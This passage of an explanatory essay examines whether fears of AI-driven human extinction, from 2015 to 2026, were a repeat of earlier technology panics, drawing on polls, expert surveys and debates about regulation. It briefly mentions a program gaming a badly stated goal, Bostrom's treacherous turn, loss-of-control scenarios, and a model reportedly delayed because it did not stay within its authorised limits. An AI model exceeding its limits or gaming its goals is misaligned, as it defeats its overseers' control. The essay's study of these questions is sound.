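In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. He saw no realistic path from existing software to a machine with a will of its own, and thought that talk of such a machine distracted people from the jobs AI might soon eliminate.

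The comparison assumes that the danger is remote and that people will have time to deal with it once it is near. The AI researcher Stuart Russell disputed the second assumption, suggesting that AI companies were more like people planning to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe. Unlike overpopulation on Mars, human-level AI was something several companies were openly trying to build.

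In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the Asilomar panel, asked AAAI's fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had not asked whether it would be dangerous. The criticism is fair, because someone can expect superintelligence in 2050 and still want to prepare for it.

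### AlphaGo and the Facebook chatbots

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a search like Deep Blue's, and many experts had thought a computer victory was another decade away. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. In the second game it made a move so unusual that commentators at first thought it was a mistake. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

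This was evidence that AI was advancing faster than expected, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the program improved its play within a design that people had given it. The government of South Korea, where the match took place, responded within days by promising about 1 trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research, evidently more from fear of falling behind than from fear of the machines.

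Some newspapers still reported runaway AI where there was none. In 2017 Facebook's researchers trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over objects such as hats and balls. They had not rewarded the programs for using proper English, so the messages turned into repetitive gibberish. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the set-up. That summer several newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, as if the company had narrowly escaped disaster.

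### Why did Musk and Altman start OpenAI?

OpenAI was partly a product of this fear. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk was afraid that one company would control the most powerful AI. Sam Altman was worried about the machines themselves. In February 2015, he made the remark about superhuman intelligence on his blog that a senator quoted to him in 2023. In an email to Musk that May, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first.

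OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Altman and others. It planned to share its research widely. The founders hoped that if many people had access to AI, they would keep one another in check.

This plan makes sense if the main danger is that one company or dictator might monopolise AI, but less sense if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, because sharing the research gives more people the chance to build one. Bostrom made much the same point in 2016. A second leading laboratory was also likely to make Google hurry. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. People who feared runaway AI had helped to create OpenAI, whose chatbot alarmed the public in 2023.

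### Was the public afraid?

In spring 2015, less than three months after the open letter, Monmouth University began a poll that found 44% of Americans worried about a threat to human existence from AI. Pollsters had not asked this question before, so nobody can say whether the famous warnings had raised the figure, but there are reasons to doubt that they had much effect. Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and they were about as worried as everyone else. Worry was also much more common among people who had not gone beyond high school (54%) than among college graduates (28%), who were presumably more likely to have read about Bostrom.

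The best survey of the period came three years later. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used YouGov to question 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They described "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They then asked people to suppose it could be developed one day and predict its overall long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts lists the answers.

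| Expected effect on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| Neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

So 34% expected harm and 26% expected benefit. The 12% includes people who expected something terrible short of extinction. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an average answer of −0.17 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), only slightly worse than neutral. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016 averaged +0.08, slightly better than neutral.

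The median respondent thought there was a 54% chance that these machines would exist by 2028, whereas researchers had predicted a 50% chance by 2061. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe asked people about 15 global risks over the next ten years, they rated AI among the least likely and least harmful. Perhaps they expected the damage to come later. They may also have had no settled view, since their answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade.

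Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether warnings changed people's minds. Some respondents read a short article quoting Musk on the danger that an AI arms race with China would lead to war, and they became slightly less supportive of military spending on AI. A similar article quoting Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity instead of destroying civilisation had no detectable effect on readers' policy preferences. One short article is limited exposure, but the result suggests that a famous name was not enough to change people's views.

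Other pollsters got higher figures with blunter questions. In April 2019, Scott Rasmussen and HarrisX found that 57% of 1,004 registered voters considered AI a threat to the human race. This was three points higher than in November, which Annie Palmer reported in the Daily Mail as a rise in fear, but a difference of up to 4.4 points could be chance if the earlier poll was about the same size. The other 43% disagreed, so apparently nobody was neutral or undecided, compared with 39% in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Only 16% of voters called the threat very serious, close to Zhang and Dafoe's 12%.

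Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* and found the four reactions in the title, in proportions that varied by country. Together, the polls suggest that a large minority of the public was uneasy and a small minority expected catastrophe. Press attention clearly rose after 2014, but no poll from before the warnings can show whether worry rose with it, so the polls do not show a wave of fear in the full sense.

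### Why did the story fade?

Musk told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and needed regulation before it was too late. Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Warnings about runaway AI became less prominent after this quarrel, although coverage of AI in general did not. The decline in warnings is hard to measure because Fast and Horvitz's data end in 2016.

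One likely reason is that no new event kept attention on the warnings. Few people could use AlphaGo, and the voice assistants that people did use often misheard them. News coverage also shifted to more immediate harms. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 problems with AI three months later, people gave priority to surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy, all widely covered in the news. They thought an AI failure that killed a tenth of humanity was less likely than any of these.

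Some of the concern had also moved into institutions, where it was less newsworthy. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) explains that the Asilomar panel led to a permanent programme of reports at Stanford University. Musk's donation paid for academic projects, and OpenAI and DeepMind had their own safety researchers. Then the pandemic gave the public a more urgent danger to think about.

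Public worry about AI continued between 2016 and 2022, even though no famous open letter warned of extinction in those years. In YouGov's British polls, support for government plans against threats from robots and AI kept growing over this period. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. His claim was reported worldwide, but most experts rejected it, and Google dismissed him in July. The public had no way to test LaMDA, but could test ChatGPT when it was released that November.

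## Was the fear of 2023 a repeat of earlier fears?

The fear of 2023 partly followed a familiar pattern. People who called it a repeat usually meant both that it followed this pattern and that it would prove as groundless as the earlier fears. The similarity doesn't show that it was groundless, because people can react to a real danger much as they do to an imaginary one.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

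The psychologist Amy Orben gives a well-known account of the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The title refers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. Orben begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Parents have since stopped worrying about radio, but researchers have asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben divides the cycle into four stages.

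1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads quickly, and people blame it for some change in society that already worries them. Many also believe in technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society while society can do little to shape technology. Editors, politicians and other respected people then speak out, usually on behalf of a vulnerable group such as children.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win publicity by taking up the cause, but leave scientists to find the answer.
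3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new technology harms all children. Only later do they ask which uses affect which children.
4. **No progress; new panic.** The research comes too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology appears, and the worry moves on to that.

Orben complains that this process wastes research, but she does not claim that the worries are always false. In her account, evidence rarely settles a panic, and people lose interest instead. She writes that although truly harmful technologies may not exist yet, it is "just a matter of time until they are" invented.

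Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new technologies, based a cartoon on Orben's article but used her cycle to make a different point. *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021) shows a paper on whether novels corrupt children, a review that finds they don't, and then a paper on whether films do. The cartoon's point depends on reviews that find no harm, but in Orben's cycle the worry usually fades without a clear answer.

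### Weiss-Blatt's technopanic

The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and two policy analysts, Thierer and Barkley, applied a similar idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They define a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, and add that the label does not mean the technology is harmless. They object to rhetoric that frightens people into extreme measures and crowds out calmer discussion.

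In their history of the episode, journalists first wrote about copyright and cheating students. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing was the turning point, and after the open letters newspapers competed to print the most alarming headline. TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list four signs of a technopanic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end of the world
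- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against technology
- demands for sweeping controls, perhaps by a world government or by military force
- silence about the costs of such measures

Some articles from the spring of 2023 fit the pattern of earlier fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky was willing to have governments bomb data centres. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a phrase from the *Dune* novels for a war in which people destroy almost all computers and robots.

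But these are signs of style, and a true warning can share them. After Hiroshima, physicists spoke of the end of civilisation, and in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The language was apocalyptic and the proposal sweeping, but nuclear weapons were as dangerous as the physicists said. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also chose their examples because they were extreme, so the examples can't show how common such writing was. Their claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention" conflicts with Allaham and colleagues' count, in which few news articles mentioned it.

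### How well does 2023 fit the pattern?

The fear of 2023 repeats Orben's cycle if all four stages occurred and the same causes drove them. The first stage is the easiest to recognise, because ChatGPT spread even faster than radio, respected people spoke out, and Geoffrey Hinton thought it naive to expect anyone to stop AI. Orben expects widespread concern once many people use a technology, which fits 2023 better than the earlier fears of thinking machines, since hardly anyone had used a robot in 1930 or a computer in 1950.

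The fear of 2023 also fits Orben's account of technology panics less well in other ways. Orben describes a technology panic as a time when the general population "is gripped by intense worry", but in April 2023 fewer than 10% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried a lot about AI's negative effects. The people who raise the alarm in her cycle also tend to think that comics or television will harm others but not themselves, whereas those who warned of extinction from AI expected to die with everyone else.

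Politicians did hand the problem to scientists. In November 2023 the British government founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own the same week. There is only partial evidence of the third stage. Pollsters mostly wrote new questions instead of repeating old ones, which is why Monmouth's comparison with 2015 is valuable. But researchers who studied loss of control could build on earlier theories, including Norbert Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes and Nick Bostrom's about treacherous turns.

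The last stage had not arrived by October 2026. No newer technology had taken AI's place, and the warnings had grown louder. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio remarked in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with slight exaggeration, that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about AI.

### Four periods compared

The table compares the two periods of alarm before 1970 with the warnings of 2014 to 2017 and with 2023.

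| | 1920–1940 | 1946–1965 | 2014–2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | *R.U.R.*, mechanical men, then the Depression | ENIAC, then the recession of 1960–61 | Progress in neural networks; Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 |
| Who warned | Writers, musicians, the Technocracy movement | Wiener, union leaders, the Triple Revolution committee | Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, some AI researchers | Leading AI researchers and heads of AI companies |
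| Had the public used the machine? | No robots, though many worked with other machines | Very few people had | Voice assistants, but nothing like AGI | Yes, over 100 million had signed up for ChatGPT |
| How soon was the danger? | Job losses at once; a revolt at no particular date | Job losses at once or within 20 years; loss of control at no particular date | Mostly decades away | Misuse at once; Hinton guessed 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people |
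| Main demands | Live music, work, a new economic system | Shorter hours, guaranteed income, public works | Safety research, a ban on autonomous weapons | A six-month pause, licences, priority for extinction risk |
| Measured fear | None | One survey of computers' image, in 1963 | 44% of Americans worried about human existence (2015) | 55% on the same question |

People feared for their jobs in all four periods, but by 2023 the danger of losing control had led to separate demands. Unlike in the earlier periods, the public could also try the machine for itself, and some of the people who had built it were giving the warnings.

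Worry was already common in 2015. The warnings of 2014 to 2017 rested on the same arguments as those of 2023 and often came from the same people. The fear of 2023 looks mostly like an old worry that returned once the technology had improved.

### Did researchers share the fear?

The main argument that 2023 was different is that experts were afraid too. Quoting famous scientists doesn't prove this, because any field has a few who are worried. In September 2026, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three other estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey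 Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or slowed it down. These people work on AI safety or chose to speak out, so their estimates are probably higher than their colleagues'.

Surveys are a better guide. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four larger surveys of people who publish at major AI conferences.

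Since 2022, the main survey question has been what probability researchers put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the surveys, researchers also estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Answers and response rate | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
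|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Not asked in this form | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2042 |

The 2022 sample comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which went to about 4,271 authors. The 2022 and 2023 estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts published the last survey only in September 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses and that 1,580 respondents remained after the removal of people invited by mistake.

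In 2016, respondents had instead divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that they gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of only 2% in a 2019 survey by other researchers, so expert worry has not risen steadily.

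The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median may exaggerate the latest change, because people tend to give round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only some of them change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points.

Researchers were already worried before ChatGPT. Their estimates of the danger hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although the expected date moved 13 years closer. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that a broad version of I. J. Good's intelligence-explosion argument was correct. Press coverage in 2023 therefore can't have created the researchers' concern, and GPT-4 didn't make the typical researcher think extinction more likely, at least in its first months.

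### How far can the surveys be trusted?

The wording of the question changed the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions.

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

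Disaster through loss of control is only one kind of AI disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI disaster overall. Yet respondents gave it the highest estimate, and the gap of 3.2 points between the means is larger than the sampling margin of about 2.3. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in its poll on extinction.

Predicted dates depended even more on how the question was asked. Respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who were asked how likely it was by certain years gave answers that implied 34 years. Researchers gave 2047 as the year for a 50% chance of full automation when asked about all tasks, but 2116, nearly 70 years later, when asked about all occupations, though the two events sound almost the same.

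A survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when people answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues mention a similar result for AI and reply that those respondents were college graduates, not researchers used to numbers. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether the lightning example changes AI researchers' estimates.

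Critics also object to the survey's 15% response rate. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't bothered to open the survey. Grace and colleagues answer that this rate is normal for a large expert survey. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that, say, one region or career stage distorted the results, but worried people in every group may still have been keener to answer.

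In the 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If everyone who did not respond thought the chance was lower, those 760 would be only about 4% of the people invited. That assumption is surely too extreme, but because the non-respondents' views are unknown, the survey can support a claim about "hundreds of published AI researchers" but not about "half of AI researchers". Researchers at the leading companies may also be under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

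Some critics distrust AI Impacts, which runs the survey, because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has made AI risk a priority. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering whether this movement should set the agenda for AI. Grace replied, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that this criticism was hard to head off, but that she had also written one of the best pieces against the case for AI risk. The sponsors' views are a good reason to check the survey's questions, but they don't change the respondents' answers.

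### Worried, but mostly about other things

The researchers' answers give little evidence that they thought doom likely. In 2023, 68.3% considered a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence more probable than a bad one. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aeroplane. About 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of the research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many may well therefore have agreed with Weiss-Blatt about the public debate while still seeing a serious risk of disaster from AI.

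Like the public, researchers were more concerned about misuse than about machines with the wrong goals. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents in the 2024 survey thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict the 10% median, because someone can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main concern.

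They also disagreed about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% preferred faster AI progress, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current speed, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports higher estimates, but for a much milder kind of disaster. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

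Researchers took the danger more seriously in the 2020s than in earlier periods, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Arthur Samuel dismissed Wiener's warning in 1960, and the Asilomar panel of 2009 was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. By the 2020s a substantial number of published researchers thought a disaster possible enough to matter, though not probable. These researchers had no special skill at forecasting.

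### Were the earlier fears wrong?

*Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) describes the public mood as "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday, fed by films, news coverage and poor knowledge of AI. It cites forecasts in which AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 0.38%. It concludes that the threat is low. But whether a fear is out of proportion depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means an average of 240 million deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million.

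The past century's fears of machines have a mixed record, although the more popular argument for calm is that they have always been wrong.

- **Fears that failed.** No robots rebelled as in *R.U.R.*, and automation did not cause permanent mass unemployment in the 1930s or the 1960s.
- **Fears that partly came true.** Sound films did put cinema musicians out of work. Military computers were as easy to break into as *WarGames* suggested, though none started a war. Wiener was right that learning machines would find unforeseen ways of meeting a badly stated goal, as the boat-racing program did.
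- **Fears that nobody has yet tested.** Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's treacherous turn require machines that did not exist. Most of those who gave warnings in 2014 expected the danger decades later, so they had not been proved wrong by 2023.

Even a long list of false alarms would not, by itself, bring the estimated risk down to a level that people could ignore. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). After three false alarms, the chance that the fourth is real would be 1 in 5. After twenty, it would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which is close to the researchers' median of 5% in 2023. The rule assumes that all the cases are alike, and the result depends on which cases are counted, such as whether novels and comic books are included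 as well as robots.

If a fear of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who looks back on such warnings will therefore find that all of them were false, whether the danger was large or small.

The earlier fears of robots and electronic brains did not come true, partly because the machines could do very little. ENIAC's staff needed days to set up a new problem, and Samuel's program could only play checkers. A system that writes, programs and acts on the internet no longer has those limits, so people have less protection than before. Similarly, inventors failed for decades to build a powered aeroplane, but this was a poor reason to expect failure in 1903, when engines had become much lighter.

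Other reasons may still hold. Governments kept up demand in the 1960s, companies adopted computers slowly, and physical tasks proved harder to automate than Wiener had expected. Every generation could also say its machine was new, so people who say this time is different need evidence about the machine itself, such as tests of what it can do without help.

Every forecast of superhuman AI that has fallen due was too early, which justifies distrust of anyone who gives a date. But experts can also forecast too late. In 2023 researchers thought AI would need about 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (discussed in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). OpenAI warned that some of the results could contain errors, but if even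 a few are correct and important enough for those journals, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

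## Did warnings of extinction serve AI companies or distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings made two charges that people often conflate. They said that talk of extinction serves AI companies by advertising their products and inviting rules that suit large firms, and that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. Either charge could be true without the other. A warning could make money for OpenAI without reducing attention to surveillance, and a warning from a professor with no financial stake could still draw news coverage away from a duller but more urgent problem.

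### Does fear sell AI?

Two days after the pause letter reached the news, Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that fear sells AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes a shorter version of the charge: "The paranoia is the marketing." Merchant used this to explain why Sam Altman would tell the public that he was "a little bit scared" of a technology he was trying to sell as widely as possible. Ordinary users, Merchant argued, want to try a service that might remake the world, and companies buy it because they are afraid that their competitors will. He thought the companies mattered more, since OpenAI was unlikely to earn most of its income from individual subscribers. He cited the historian David Noble, who had found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

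This explanation fits the fear of job loss better than the fear of extinction. A manager who hears that AI can do the work of ten copywriters has an obvious reason to buy it. A warning of extinction helps sales only indirectly, by suggesting that the product is powerful.

It is also hard to find the effect in the figures. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. The timing supports them, because Microsoft had agreed its $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January, before either open letter. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group is not neutral.)

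Morozov (2023), in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the New York Times, described an ideology, "A.G.I.-ism", whose followers believe that AGI is inevitable and that a safe version would be good for everyone. He argued that even people who warn that AGI must be made safe help to promote it, because they take for granted that it is coming. He expected companies to offer hospitals, police forces and other public services cheap AI at first, then raise prices once they depended on it, as Uber had done with its passengers. This could work even if AGI never existed, just as Theranos had won over much of the American elite with a blood test that it never managed to build.

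Morozov called Altman the face of an "A.G.I. lobby". He thought its members were spreading free-market ideas without knowing it, and he did not accuse them of lying.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known argument about regulation in a June 2023 essay. He compared calls to regulate AI with the campaign for Prohibition in the United States, which two groups supported (Fortune, 2023). The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the "Bootleggers" expected to get rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win such campaigns and the sincere reformers are left wondering what went wrong (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In the case of AI, he said, the bootleggers are chief executives who "stand to make more money" if the government protects a few approved companies from start-ups and free, open-source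 models (quoted in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*).

Licensing can favour large companies because it takes a smaller share of their revenue. Suppose a licence and the tests it requires cost $5 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, but a company with $10 million would spend half. Altman's proposal to the Senate covered only the most capable models, so most start-ups would not have paid these costs until they tried to compete directly with OpenAI. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups.

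The companies' lobbying only partly fits his theory. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and so should not face the strictest rules in the planned AI Act. The month he testified to the Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

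A 2024 California bill was a better test, because it required safety measures against catastrophe only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have gained little from it, but one sincerely afraid of catastrophe might have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

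In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Andreessen had accused AI executives of seeking regulation for profit, but later that year his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the same political fund, which had more than $100 million to spend on electing candidates friendly to the industry.

This record doesn't rule out regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. A company can call for regulation in general while fighting each law it dislikes, and one federal law written with its help might suit it better than fifty state laws. But the companies seem to have wanted light regulation more than rules that would keep competitors out.

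### Benefit, belief and truth

Proof that Altman gained from talk of extinction would not show that he made it up, let alone that it was false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about fires, but it may still believe its own warnings, and the danger of fire is real.

New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes this point about Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Both kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but "they might actually believe it, too". Altman had expressed the same fear in 2015, when he had no AI product to advertise. (He was about to raise money for an AI laboratory, so even that evidence is not entirely clean.)

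Musk's interest in the pause letter differed from Altman's. Common Dreams cited a report that he was then planning a start-up to compete with OpenAI. A six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up. His foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

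Many people who gave warnings had no company to promote. More than 100 AI professors signed the extinction statement, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak more freely, had no obvious commercial reason to frighten people, though at 75 he gave up few years of salary by leaving.

Four of the critics, including Mitchell, answered this too, writing that academics were enjoying an "AI summer" and mostly depended on Silicon Valley for money. Professors can gain grants and attention from a frightening subject, but so can professors who study bias or surveillance, and disqualifying everyone who might benefit would leave nobody to listen to.

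Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than signatures. Merchant proposed such a test in 2023, when he wrote that people who really thought their product was dangerous would not attach it to a search engine used by billions. Altman replied that OpenAI had to release its models early to make its mistakes while the stakes were low.

By 2026 some companies were delaying models. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, however, and Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. These delays count against the idea that the warnings were only advertising. But an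 AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell and could expose the company to lawsuits, so a company with no fear of extinction might have delayed it too.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees of several rival companies had also signed a statement, asking Washington to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development. They were worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately, which made it easier to sign.

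In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Merchant had thought that OpenAI's careful image would lead people to believe its warnings. Yet 73% of the same respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so many people must be afraid without trusting the executives. Distrust may even add to the fear, since a dangerous machine is more worrying when the people in charge of it seem unreliable.

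### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Its authors included Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who were unhappy that the letter cited it. They published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from the companies building real systems. They named three present harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They also thought that describing software as a mind is itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's answers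 and blame the machine for what its makers did.

The four wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media clearly and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

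The letter's four critics went too far in claiming that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs, and the critics welcomed their proposal to watermark synthetic content. The critics' complaint is stronger for data workers and artists, whom the signatories had not mentioned. Both the critics and the signatories wanted companies to be liable for harm.

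In June 2023 the journal Nature joined the critics with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race one another, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial thus made both charges, presenting the neglect of present harms as a result of the companies' interests.

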